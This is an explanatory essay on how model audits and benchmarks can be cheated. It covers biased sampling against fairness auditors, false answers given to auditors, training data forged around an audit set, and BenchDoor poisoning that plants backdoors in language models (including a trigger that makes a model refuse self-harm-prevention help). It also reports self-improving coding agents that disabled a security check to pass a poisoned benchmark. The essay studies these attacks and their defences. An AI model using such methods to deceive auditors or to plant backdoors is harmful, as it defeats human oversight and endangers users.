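Whether the auditor catches the lender depends heavily on the size of the samples. To lower group A's approval rate from 70% to 60%, the lender must raise the share of its published members with incomes of 0.3 or less from 30% to 40%. This shifts the group's cumulative share by 0.1, and the lender must shift group B's by the same amount. With about 100 people from each group in both samples, a difference must reach roughly 0.19 to be significant in the KS test at the 5% level. With 1,000 in each, the threshold falls to about 0.06,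 and the auditor should catch the lender nearly every time. A larger reference sample wouldn't be enough on its own, because with 100 published cases per group the threshold would be near 0.14 even if she knew the true distribution of incomes exactly.

The lender has more freedom if its decisions are partly random. Fukuchi and colleagues also tried a lender that approves each applicant with a probability that rises with income and is 0.2 higher for group A. Two people with the same income and group can get different decisions, so the lender can publish whichever case it needs without distorting the income distribution. It could claim almost any approval rate between 25% and 95% without detection, whereas under the fixed rule it could safely claim only 60%. A lender whose decisions depend on facts missing from the auditor's reference data would presumably have similar freedom, since those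 decisions would look random to her.

The other two experiments used real records. The first used records from COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that it tended to give Black defendants higher scores than white ones. The attacker published 2,000 of 4,000 records, and the auditor held 1,278 others as a reference set. The second used the Adult data set, which contains census records on income, and a classifier trained on it that favours men. The attacker published 2,000 of 20,000 records, and the reference set had 18,842. In both experiments, at suitable settings, the stealthy sample was about as close to the reference set as a random sample would have been. Fukuchi and colleagues measured closeness only by the Wasserstein distance, because they found the available tests for data with many features too weak, so they reported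 no detection rate for these experiments.

Fukuchi and colleagues also prove a limit on how well an auditor using the KS test can detect a stealthy sample. She sees either an honest or a stealthy sample, each with probability one half, and guesses which it is. Her advantage is how far her chance of guessing correctly differs from one half. It can't exceed a bound that grows with the Wasserstein distance, plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows. The proof assumes that no narrow range of values holds too much of the data. Because this auditor fully knows the true distribution, Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that a realistic one, who knows less, would do even worse. That follows only for auditors who use the KS test, which handles one number per case. The attack makes the bound as small as it can, but that may still not be very small.

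The weakest assumption is that the auditor sees only the decisions the lender publishes. If her 200 reference cases included the lender's decisions, she could ignore the lender's sample and compute the gap herself. She would expect to find a gap of 20 points, with a margin of error of about ±13, and could distinguish it from zero roughly five times in six.

### Leaving mistakes out of an accuracy test

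Selection works on accuracy too. With the spam filters described earlier, 53 omissions were enough to pass the weak one, while failing the sound one took 401. For a test of n cases, a model with accuracy a and a pass mark p, the manipulator has to omit

- at least n(1 − a/p) mistakes to pass a weak model
- more than n(a − p)/(1 − p) correct answers to fail a sound one

At a pass mark of 95%, dividing by 1 − p multiplies the sound filter's lead by 20. The imbalance grows with the pass mark. At 99%, omitting 11 mistakes makes a 98% accurate filter pass, while making a 99.5% accurate filter fail requires omitting 501 correct answers. At 50%, the numbers are nearly equal, since a 45% accurate model passes after 100 omissions and a 55% accurate model fails after 101.

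Omission therefore produces false passes far more easily than false fails, at least when the manipulator starts with a fixed test and can only remove cases. A company that publishes 1,000 cases out of 10,000 can also substitute one case for another. A random sample would contain about 100 of the weak filter's mistakes, and the company would have to replace about 50 of them with cases the filter got right to bring the total down to 50. Someone who wanted to fail the sound filter would need 51 mistakes in the sample instead of about 30, which takes about 21 substitutions. These are the same numbers as for editing the answer key.

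Comparing distributions would be a poor way to catch the 53 omissions. They can't change any cumulative share by more than 0.053, and a difference must be about 0.062 to be significant in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of the remaining 947 emails against 1,000 independent ones. An evaluator who wrote down the number of cases before the test could catch the omissions by counting the cases disclosed.

### A supervisor who holds all the data

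In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), the investigator has much more information. A company submits a sample to an auditor, and a supervisory authority that holds the full data then checks whether the sample is representative. The auditor calculates disparate impact by dividing the lower group's rate of positive decisions by the higher group's. Regulators often require a ratio of at least 0.8, so the lender in the loan example, with 50/70 or 0.71, would fail.

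The supervisor runs seven statistical tests. The company knows which ones, so it can generate 100 samples at each setting, run the tests privately and submit the best sample that passes them all. The table shows the highest ratio the company achieved with any method.

| Data set | Full data | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| EMP (employment) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
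| INC (income) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| MOB (mobility) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| PUC (public coverage) | 0.32 | 0.35 | no gain |
| TRA (travel to work) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BAF (bank fraud) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On three of the seven data sets, the company reached 0.8 undetected at both sample sizes. INC and TRA started not far below 0.8. BAF started at 0.35, but only about 1% of its cases are positive, so changing a few cases moves the ratio a lot. On the other four, the company could improve its ratio but not pass. Methods that invented new people or altered their features were mostly easier to detect than those that reweighted real cases or swapped one for another.

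These results are less bleak than those of Fukuchi and colleagues, and larger samples left the company less room to cheat on every data set. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to use large samples and several different tests, and not to let the company choose the sample freely. A supervisor who has data on all the decisions could compute the ratio directly, so the tests are mainly useful for showing that the company cheated.

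### Altering the answers instead

Auditors can choose the cases themselves by sending their own queries to the model, but the company can then give them different answers from the ones it gives its users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what came up. The regulators' searches would have made scams look rarer than they were on the platform as a whole.

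The company needs to give very few false answers. It has to change at least (|d| − ε) × n_min answers, rounded up, where d is the true gap, ε is the gap the auditor tolerates and n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, two changed answers hide a gap that is one percentage point over the tolerated level. For the lender's 20-point gap and 200 queries, the formula gives 20, which matches the number of substitutions in the published sample. An audit with few members of one group is especially easy to cheat, because each answer about that group changes its rate more.

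One defence, described in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), is for the auditor to check the company's answers on a set of cases whose correct answers she already knows. If the company's answers disagree with hers more often than a good model's should, she concludes that the company is lying. She has to keep these cases private, because a company that knows them can look for answers that are both fair and close enough to hers to pass. Under the paper's assumptions, such answers always exist.

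The company's best strategy is to reach parity while changing as few answers as possible. Developers already have software for this, because methods for repairing an unfair model solve the same problem. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues turned four repair methods into attacks and tried them on census data, where models predict whether someone has a job, and on photographs of celebrities, where a model predicts features such as a smile. The attacks could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, which in most cases was the model's whole gap.

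The researchers then set the auditor's tolerance at the error rate of the best model they had trained for each task and increased her budget from 100 to 5,000 queries. The gap that the company could hide fell to zero only for smile detection. Good models agree closely about whether someone is smiling, so false answers stand out. Predicting employment is harder, so the auditor has to allow for many ordinary mistakes and can't distinguish a few falsified answers from them. If her own labels show no gap between the groups, in theory she has no chance of catching this attack, because answers adjusted towards parity also move closer to her labels.

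### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues try to stop the company from learning which answers the auditor looks at. The company first labels a large set of candidate cases and commits to the labels cryptographically, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves the labels for a random part of the set through private information retrieval, which lets her look up entries in a database without revealing which ones. She also includes some verification queries whose true answers she already has from another source, for instance from using the company's public service like any other customer. If the company's label for one of these queries differs from the true answer, she knows that the company has manipulated its labels.

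If the company alters m of n answers and the auditor has k verification queries, her chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognize a verification query as such. In the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, a company that wants to hide half its gap in an ordinary audit has to change 39 of 1,389 answers. When it doesn't know which half of 2,778 candidates the auditor will check, it has to allow for an unlucky draw, and the calculation has it remove the whole gap by changing 156 labels. The altered share doubles from 2.8% to 5.6%. With 50 verification queries, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%, and with five it rises from 11% to 21%.

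Godinot and colleagues calculated these chances from the formula and didn't measure them against a live opponent. The method also helps little when a group is small. In a data set of hate speech on Twitter, the smaller language group made up about 8% of the candidates and the gap was under one point. Using 50 verification queries raised the chance of detection there from 1.5% to only 2.8%.

The company still knows the candidate set, and the protocol allows it to propose the cases. If the auditor doesn't check that they are representative, the company can choose them by stealthily biased sampling and label them all honestly, and the verification queries would reveal nothing wrong.

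### Auditors who report false results

An auditor may also work for the company. Hospitals, employers and campaign groups often hold only small and unusual collections of cases, so they have good reason to pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies auditors who keep their queries private and share only four counts: how many cases they tried from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision.

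In one experiment, 20 honest auditors measured how often a language model flagged online comments about Christians and about Muslims as toxic. The true gap between the two rates was 23 points. Two more auditors, working for the provider, reported large numbers of unflagged comments about one group, which brought the pooled gap within the range that counts as fair. Adding a third such auditor reversed the gap. Discarding unusual reports doesn't solve the problem, because some come from honest auditors whose cases are needed to represent the whole population.

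Biswas and colleagues instead collect the counts in rounds, with the same number of queries from every auditor in each round. They compare each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones and give less weight to any that don't fit. This exposes an attacker who keeps adjusting his counts to cancel everyone else's, because an honest auditor draws from the same collection every time and her rates stay fairly steady. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair. Models close to the limit were harder to protect, since a small error can change the verdict.

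The defence assumes that someone has vetted the auditors, that the dishonest ones don't coordinate, and that the provider answers audit queries as it would answer anyone else's. The consistency check also wouldn't catch an attacker who reported the same false rates in every round. The fixed number of queries would limit the attacker's influence, but less so as more auditors joined the attack.

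## Models trained to pass a test they have already seen

An auditor can pick representative cases, use a correct answer key and score every answer properly, and still pass a weak model if the provider saw the cases before it finished training the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that this can happen even when the audit rests on mathematical proofs. Their example is an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. The auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, while the company wants to keep the model secret from competitors. Cryptographers have designed audits that seem to satisfy both.

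### Sealing a model and proving its accuracy

These audits start with a commitment. The company combines the numbers that make up its model with a random string and gives the auditor a short fingerprint of the result. The auditor can't work out the model from the fingerprint (cryptographers call this hiding), and the company can't later produce a different model that matches it (binding).

The company then gives a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind friend doubts that two balls, one red and one green, are different. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anyone who sees colours can say whether he swapped them. Someone bluffing would have to guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. The friend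 becomes convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

A proof of accuracy is far more complicated, but it does the same job. The company convinces the auditor that the committed model gets, say, at least 95% of a given 1,000 claims right, and she learns nothing more about the model. Afterwards, the company can send each customer a proof that the same model made the decision on their claim. This rules out the trick described earlier, in which a company answers auditors differently from users.

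The proof covers only those 1,000 claims. The auditor cares about the claims that customers will file next year, and the score on the audit set is evidence about those only if the company had no chance to fit the model to the set. In the basic scheme that Luck and colleagues criticize, the company commits to its model after the auditor sends it the audit set. They add that when one company audits another's model, the auditor typically discloses the test data, and nothing ensures that the other company has finished its model by then.

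### Building training data around the audit set

The simplest way to exploit this would be to program the model to look up the audit claims. Some schemes prevent that by also requiring the provider to prove that it ran a specified training procedure on a committed set of training data. The attack Luck and colleagues call data forging still works under this requirement, because the provider follows the procedure correctly but uses forged data.

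They demonstrate it on decision trees. A decision tree sorts a case by asking a series of questions about one feature at a time, such as "Is the claim above $5,000?", until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The provider builds the training data as follows:

1. It includes every audit claim with its correct answer.
2. For each audit claim and each feature, it adds two false claims, one with that feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. Both have the answer "deny".
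3. It trains a tree in the usual way until every leaf contains only one kind of answer.

Suppose an audit claim comes from a 40-year-old, is for $5,000 and should be approved. The provider adds denied claims for $5,000 from people aged 39 and 41, and denied claims from 40-year-olds for $4,999 and $5,001. The tree then has to draw a tiny box around the approved claim to separate it from its four neighbours. With ten features instead of two, each audit claim gets 20 false neighbours, so an audit set of 1,000 leads to 21,000 training records.

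Luck and colleagues prove that the finished tree approves a claim only if every one of its features lies within the chosen small distance of the same audit claim. Because a tree splits on one feature at a time, a leaf that contains two points differing in only one feature also contains every point between them. An approving leaf that extended beyond the chosen distance from its audit claim would therefore contain one of the denied neighbours, which is impossible once every leaf holds a single kind of answer. The tree gets all the audit claims right and denies nearly all other claims.

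The researchers used six public data sets of the kind used to study fairness, including the Adult and COMPAS data from the previous section. The audit set had 1,000 cases (500 for the smallest data set). To make the model as bad as possible, they gave each false neighbour the opposite of the audit case's correct answer and also flipped the labels on the ordinary training data. In one of these attacks, the tree scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on new cases from the same population.

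A coin toss would score 50% on a two-class task, so this tree was built to give wrong answers, and any company that deployed it would soon receive complaints. The insurance version is more plausible because the company gains from it. On census data about employment, where "deny" stood for one of the two answers, the tree denied almost every fresh case, but its denial rate on the audit set stayed close to that of an honestly trained model. Its accuracy on fresh cases fell to roughly 60%, the approximate share of those cases that should have been denied.

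A similar method hides unfairness. The provider gives the audit cases random answers, so that men and women receive positive decisions at about the same rate, and labels their neighbours by sex. On three data sets, the gap between the two rates was close to zero on the audit set and close to 100 percentage points on fresh cases. This method would fail an audit that also checked accuracy, because a tree that learned random answers gets only about half of the audit cases right.

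Other kinds of model are harder to control this precisely. XGBoost, which combines hundreds of small trees, got the audit cases wrong until Luck and colleagues put many copies of each into the training data. The attack then worked on all three data sets they tried. It worked less well with neural networks, which averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on other cases over ten runs on the employment data. At that level, they would falsely pass an audit with a pass mark of 85%, but not 95%.

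### Knowing only part of the test

Luck and colleagues report that their attacks on accuracy and fairness still work when the provider knows only a small fraction of the audit set. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of knowing less of the set, because a single setting controls both how many audit cases the provider surrounds with false neighbours and how many ordinary training labels it flips.

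Simple arithmetic limits what a small leak can do. If the provider knows a share k of the audit set and gets all of it right, and the model has true accuracy a, the expected score is

k + (1 − k)a

For a model with 30% true accuracy to reach a pass mark of 95%, the provider must know roughly 93% of the test set in advance, compared with half for the weak spam filter in the first section. A provider that knows a tenth of the set can expect to pass only a model that is already close to the mark, with a true accuracy of at least about 94.4%.

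### Why statistical tests missed the forgery

An auditor might ask for a proof that the provider's training data resembles the audit set, and researchers have built zero-knowledge versions of statistical tests for this. Luck and colleagues tried Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two samples, and Levene's test, which compares their spread. They beat both by adding more copies of the audit cases to the training data. Each copy pulls the averages of the training data closer to those of the audit set. The copies have correct answers, so they don't interfere with the attack. Luck and colleagues prove that with enough copies, the forged data passes Welch's test on every feature.

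The forged data matched the audit set better than honest data did. In one of the two classes, the t statistic for age, which is zero when the training and audit sets have the same mean, averaged 0.65 for honest training data and 0.003 for forged data. At the usual 5% threshold, the tests should wrongly flag about one honest data set in 20, but they never flagged the forged data.

A match this close could make an auditor suspicious. Luck and colleagues reply that an attacker can loosen the match, at a greater risk of failing the audit. They consider other statistical tests unlikely to do better, but their theorem doesn't rule out one obvious check. It shows that forged training data looks like the audit set, not that it looks like honest training data. Honest data would contain few copies of audit cases, and the forged data is full of them. Requiring a proof that no training record lies very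 close to an audit case might therefore expose this attack, though they didn't test this, and a provider that expected the check might find a way around it.

### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. They stress that the cryptography in these schemes is sound. However, the schemes offer no guarantee about new data.

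Confidential-PROFITT, P2NIA and Confidential-DPproof are vulnerable outright. Confidential-PROFITT certifies the fairness of decision trees on data that the provider chooses, and assumes that the provider commits to its real training data. In P2NIA, the provider supplies both the test cases and the model's answers, so it could make up answers that look fair. Confidential-DPproof certifies differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record has much influence on the model. Training adds an amount of random noise calculated to hide one record, so if the provider copies someone's record many times, the noise no longer hides that person. The provider can do this without knowing any audit set. Papernot co-wrote the review, Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof.

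Three other schemes (zkCNN, ezDPS and a scheme for decision trees) are vulnerable under some conditions. Their descriptions don't specify when the provider sees the test data, but they suggest using public data sets, which a provider could study in advance.

The remaining three resist data forging in different ways. FairProof issues a separate fairness certificate for each customer and needs no audit set. OATH checks the model's decisions on customers' queries after deployment, so it resists forging even if the provider chose the data for the initial audit. In a scheme by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to the model before the client reveals the test set. Both sides also deposit money, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised.

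### Committing before the test exists

Luck and colleagues turn this order of events into a general remedy:

1. The provider commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws n new cases at random from the population of interest and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model performs well enough on them.

The provider can still forge its training data, but it doesn't know which cases to build the data around.

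Their security definition limits both false passes and false fails. Let t be the highest error rate the use allows and δ a margin for chance variation in the sample of new cases. The auditor accepts the model if its error rate on those cases is at most t + δ. With high probability, an honest provider's model should pass if its true error rate is at most t, and any model should fail if its true error rate is above t + 2δ, however the provider produced it. Models with true error rates between these limits may pass or fail. The commitment must also be binding, and the auditor must learn nothing about the model except that it meets the requirement.

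With t at 3% and δ at one percentage point, the auditor would accept a measured accuracy of 96% or more. The sound spam filter from the first section, with 97% true accuracy, would almost certainly pass, and any filter with true accuracy below 95% would almost certainly fail. Luck and colleagues calculate that with 40,000 test cases, the probability of either mistake is below one in 1,000. With a tolerance of two points, 10,000 cases are enough.

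These figures come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent draws is likely to stray from its true value. For a model that the provider fixed before the draw, the probability that measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by δ or more is at most

e^(−2nδ²)

To rule out an overstatement of more than two points with 99% confidence, the auditor sets this equal to 0.01 with δ = 0.02, which gives n = ln(100)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 5,760 fresh cases. Luck and colleagues use a version that also covers understatements, which would require about 6,620. Halving the tolerance to one point quadruples the one-sided requirement to about 23,000.

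The number doesn't depend on how many customers the company has, what kind of model it uses or how accurate the model is. The bound is cautious because it applies so generally. If the auditor knew that true accuracy was near 90%, the usual approximation would give the same assurance with about 1,220 cases. Testing fairness takes more cases because the auditor has to estimate two rates instead of one. Luck and colleagues derive a bound under which measuring a gap between two groups to within two points with 99% confidence takes about 30,000 cases from the smaller group.

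Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover the forging attack, because the provider chooses the tree after seeing the test cases. A tree with 30% true accuracy would have practically no chance of scoring 95% on 1,000 fresh cases if the provider had committed to it in advance. Retakes also weaken the guarantee. If the auditor allows ten attempts, each on 5,760 new cases, the chance that at least one score is more than two percentage points too high can be as much as 10%.

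The main drawback of the remedy is that every audit needs newly collected and correctly labelled cases, because the provider normally sees the cases during the audit and the auditor can't safely use them again. The proof also tends to need more computing as the number of cases grows. An auditor can avoid collecting new data each time by using secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs, or by checking the model's decisions on real customers throughout its use. Luck and colleagues leave comparing these options to later work. They also have no full remedy for the attack on differential privacy, because a differential privacy certificate concerns training data, which the provider necessarily chooses.

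### When the benchmark's author is the attacker

Even a fresh test measures only average accuracy. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one case in 1,000, a model that gets every triggered case wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The auditor would expect about six triggered cases among 5,760 fresh ones, and unless she knew the trigger, the model's errors on them would look like ordinary mistakes.

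In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) study how someone could use a benchmark to plant a backdoor in another company's model. A benchmark is a public test that many developers use to compare models. Developers want high scores, so they train on the practice questions that come with a benchmark or on data that others sell or share to improve scores. Some also train on the test questions themselves, by accident or to climb the rankings, as later cases show. A benchmark's author therefore influences what data other developers' models are trained on.

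An ordinary backdoor attack tries to leave the model's normal performance unchanged so that nobody notices. That gives a developer no reason to use the attacker's data. Wu and colleagues' attacks, which they call BenchDoor, are meant to raise the model's score on the published benchmark when it trains on the attacker's data, and also to plant a backdoor that works on new inputs. They measure the backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of new inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

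The five scenarios differ in whether the attacker controls the training data, the test data or both, and in how the developer uses the data. Wu and colleagues tried each one on three tasks with two models, for 30 configurations in total. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the six configurations in each scenario.

| Scenario | Attacker controls | Developer trains on | Score gain (points) | Attack success |
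|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Training data | That training data | 2.28 to 37.26 | 91.67% to 100% |
| Direct reuse | Test data | The test items | 19.44 to 53.24 | 87.33% to 100% |
| Rewriting | Test data | Test items reworded by a language model | 19.16 to 42.76 | 94.33% to 100% |
| Rewriting and filtering | Test data | Reworded items, minus those too close to the originals | 17.48 to 42.12 | 90.33% to 100% |
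| Joint control | Both | The training data only | 14.76 to 46.76 | 82.33% to 100% |

Every configuration met both goals. For MMLU, the test of general knowledge, the attacker poisoned 5% of the examples. The trigger was marking the answer options (A) instead of A., and the backdoor made the model choose the first option regardless of its content. For TweetEval, which asks whether a tweet is positive, neutral or negative, the attacker poisoned 10% of the examples, and the backdoor made the model label texts about artificial intelligence negative. For FalseReject, which measures whether a chatbot refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics, the attacker used 2% of the training examples to teach the model to refuse requests for help with preventing self-harm or drug overdoses.

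The FalseReject backdoor would do the most obvious harm, since it makes a model refuse people who need help while the developer sees a better score. When the attacker poisoned only the training data, the benchmark contained no requests on the topics the backdoor targeted. The models refused fewer of the benchmark's harmless requests, so their scores rose by about 37 points.

### Scores that no honest model could reach

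When the attacker poisons the test data, the answer key contains the wrong answers that the backdoor is meant to produce. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score only 95% on the poisoned MMLU test and 90% on the poisoned TweetEval test. The models that trained directly on the test items scored between 98.98% and 100%. A developer who trusted the key would think these models were excellent. They would have to know how many answers were wrong to recognize from the scores that the models had learned the key.

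The same poisoned key lowers the scores of models that haven't trained on it. Before any extra training, the two models scored between 1.7 and 6 points lower on the poisoned versions of MMLU and TweetEval than on the clean ones. The two TweetEval versions also contain somewhat different tweets, so the key may not explain the whole drop. A loss of this size could make a sound model near the pass mark fail, while a contaminated competitor ranks first.

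In the joint-control scenario, the attacker builds a shortcut into both the training data and the test, which contains no triggered examples. Each MMLU question comes with an instruction in one of four wordings, depending on the position of the correct answer. The wordings mean the same thing, so a person would have little reason to notice. The models learned to read the answer from the instruction, and their scores rose from about 63% and 56% before training to above 99%, though they may have learned little about the subjects. The developer has followed good practice by keeping the training and test data apart. Fresh questions from someone other than the benchmark's author would expose the shortcut, because the instruction would no longer indicate the answer, but they probably wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

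### Rewording and filtering

Developers who want to avoid contamination often remove training examples that closely resemble test items. In the filtering scenario, Wu and colleagues discarded any reworded example that scored at least 0.7 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. This barely reduced the attack's success, because the filter detects copied wording, which was not the trigger.

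Whether a trigger survives rewording depends on what it is. One comparison of four triggers on MMLU used three commercial language models to reword the questions. Odd words the attacker had inserted disappeared every time, and invisible characters almost every time. Bracketed option letters always survived, and artificial intelligence as a topic survived at least 99.58% of the time. A faithful rewording keeps the question's subject, so a trigger that is part of the subject survives.

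Two standard filters for poisoned data also failed. One flags inputs that a language model assigns low probability to, on the theory that poisoned text reads strangely. The other flags training examples whose stated answers the model still assigns low probability to after some training. When Wu and colleagues set the first filter to flag at most 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU examples and none of the other poisoned examples.

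This failure is less worrying than it sounds, because the filters flagged surprising or poorly learned examples, while the poisoned examples were less surprising than the clean ones and the models had learned their answers unusually well. On TweetEval and FalseReject, the second filter ranked essentially every poisoned example as less suspicious than every clean one, so a defender could have separated them almost perfectly by reversing it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the filters might help. An attacker who expected this could presumably adapt, but the results don't show that poisoned benchmark data is undetectable.

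### How far the BenchDoor results reach

Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, which have three to four billion parameters and are far smaller than the systems leading companies sell. All three tasks involve text. They ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. They also didn't test whether a higher score would persuade a real developer to use the data, a decision that also depends on reputation, price and company policy.

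The success rates of 82.33% to 100% partly reflect the choice of poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues chose each task's poisoning rate after seeing how success varied with the rate in the Qwen model. On TweetEval, poisoning 1% of the training data produced at least 99% success when the attacker controlled that data. When the attacker controlled only the test, success stayed below 8% even at 2% poisoning. Wu and colleagues suggest this was because the test had few items about artificial intelligence, which gave the model too narrow a range of examples to learn from.

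The main results also give the attack success rate only after training, not before. This matters most for FalseReject. Before the attack, the models scored only 50% to 63% on a measure that falls with each refusal, so they would probably have refused some of the triggered requests even without the attack.

The attack worked much less well with direct preference optimization, another common training method, in which the developer trains the model on pairs of responses to favor one response in each pair. Two other models were trained this way with 10% of the pairs poisoned, and the attacker's negative view of artificial intelligence appeared in 30% and 7% of their responses to new prompts. Both models had learned to rate the attacker's response above the alternative in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this seldom carried over to the responses they generated.

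A poisoned benchmark can also affect a system whose underlying model never changes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested coding agents that take a benchmark, look at their results and rewrite their own tools or instructions to do better. (Kohno also co-wrote the BenchDoor paper.) The agents could pass the poisoned benchmark only by switching off a standard security check. When the attack succeeded, they kept doing this on unrelated, harmless tasks, and up to 30 of their 30 solutions were insecure. Agents that had improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure solutions in 30.

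Whether the attack worked depended on the system. One of the three agents became vulnerable only after Roesner and Kohno changed its internal instructions, which a real attacker couldn't do, and some models resisted. But where the attack succeeded, removing the poisoned benchmark often didn't undo it. Several agents that went on improving themselves on clean tasks kept the insecure behavior because the new tests didn't penalize it.

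## Wrong labels and wrong reference answers in published tests

Answer keys also contain wrong answers that nobody planted. Researchers have often treated the labels in well-known test sets as correct, even when hurried online workers or automatic routines produced them. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten widely used test sets for mistakes: six of images, three of text and one of sound.

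One of the sets has 50 million drawings, so checking every label by hand was out of the question. They used a method called confident learning to pick out the suspicious ones:

1. They took a model that had not trained on a given example and recorded the probability it assigned to each class.
2. For each class, they averaged the model's probability over the examples that carried that label. The average served as a threshold, since it showed how confident the model usually was about that class.
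3. If a picture was labelled "tiger" but the model's probability for "cheetah" reached the cheetah threshold, they counted it as a likely error. From these counts they estimated how many labels in the whole set were wrong.
4. If the estimate was 5,000, they flagged the 5,000 examples where the given label trailed the model's favourite alternative by the most.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest sets. Each worker chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the check cost about $1,600.

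The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for the 50 million drawings. ImageNet, the large collection of photographs, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000, or 5.83%.

These are low estimates, because nobody had looked at the examples the method didn't flag. For ImageNet, experts later examined 1,000 unflagged images, one drawn at random from each class, and found problems with 16% of the labels. Unflagged images make up 89% of the set, so this adds about 14 percentage points and brings the estimate to roughly 20%. More than half of the problems were pictures that fit two labels. The given label isn't exactly wrong in those cases, but a model that names the other object is still marked wrong.

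### Rewarded for repeating the labellers' mistakes

For 1,428 of the ImageNet images, most of the workers agreed on a replacement label. Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 published networks on these images alone, first with the old labels and then with the corrected ones. The table shows four of the networks.

| Network | Old labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (small) | 6.5% | 34th | 82.4% | 1st |
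| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.5% | 20th | 73.7% | 2nd |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.9% | 9th | 66.8% | 28th |
| NASNet-large (large) | 19.6% | 1st | 66.3% | 29th |

This is probably because the networks learned from labels with the same kinds of mistakes. If annotators tend to call a certain kind of tiger a cheetah, a network with enough capacity can learn which tigers they get wrong and call those cheetahs too. Its mistake then counts as correct on the test. NASNet-large matched the wrong label on 280 of the 1,428 images, and ResNet-18 on only 93.

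The same thing could happen with spam filters. Suppose annotators have marked 50 newsletters in a test of 1,000 emails as spam, although the recipients had subscribed to them. One filter has learned the same error and calls all 50 newsletters spam. It gets 940 of the other 950 emails right, so it scores 99% when its true accuracy is 94%. A second filter gets all 50 newsletters right and 930 of the others, so it scores 93% when its true accuracy is 98%. With a pass mark of 95%, the weak filter passes and the sound one fails. On average, random labeling errors don't reverse the order of models, because they shrink every gap between them by the same factor.

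Correcting the labels left the ranking on the full ImageNet test essentially unchanged, because the 1,428 mislabelled images are only 2.9% of those with an agreed label. To simulate a noisier test, Northcutt and colleagues raised the share of mislabelled images by randomly removing correctly labelled ones. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 once that share reached about 9%. This is about three times the original share, though they call the increase slight. They found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, but it is based on only 18 mislabelled images.

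Network size probably isn't the full explanation either. The two versions of ResNet-50, from different software libraries, rank 26 places apart on the corrected labels. The top 12 networks all come from PyTorch, while NASNet-large comes from Keras. Within PyTorch's ResNet family, the smallest network still does best (82.4%, against 70.5% for the largest), so size seems to matter somewhat. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that developers may also have tuned the larger networks on these same images over the years.

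### Why a nearly perfect model suffers most

The chatbots of today mostly face questions with a reference answer, and a wrong reference answer works a little differently from a flipped label. A spam filter that misreads an email always agrees with a flipped label, but a model that gets a maths problem wrong will seldom hit on the same wrong number as the key. If a share e of the reference answers is wrong and the model never reproduces them, a model with true accuracy a scores

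a(1 − e)

The table shows what this does when 5% of the key is wrong.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent mistakes that are the test's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

The faulty key matters little when testing a mediocre model, but it accounts for most of an excellent model's apparent mistakes. It also makes improvements among the best models look smaller than they are. A model with 99% true accuracy makes half as many mistakes as one with 98%, but on this test it appears to make only 14% fewer.

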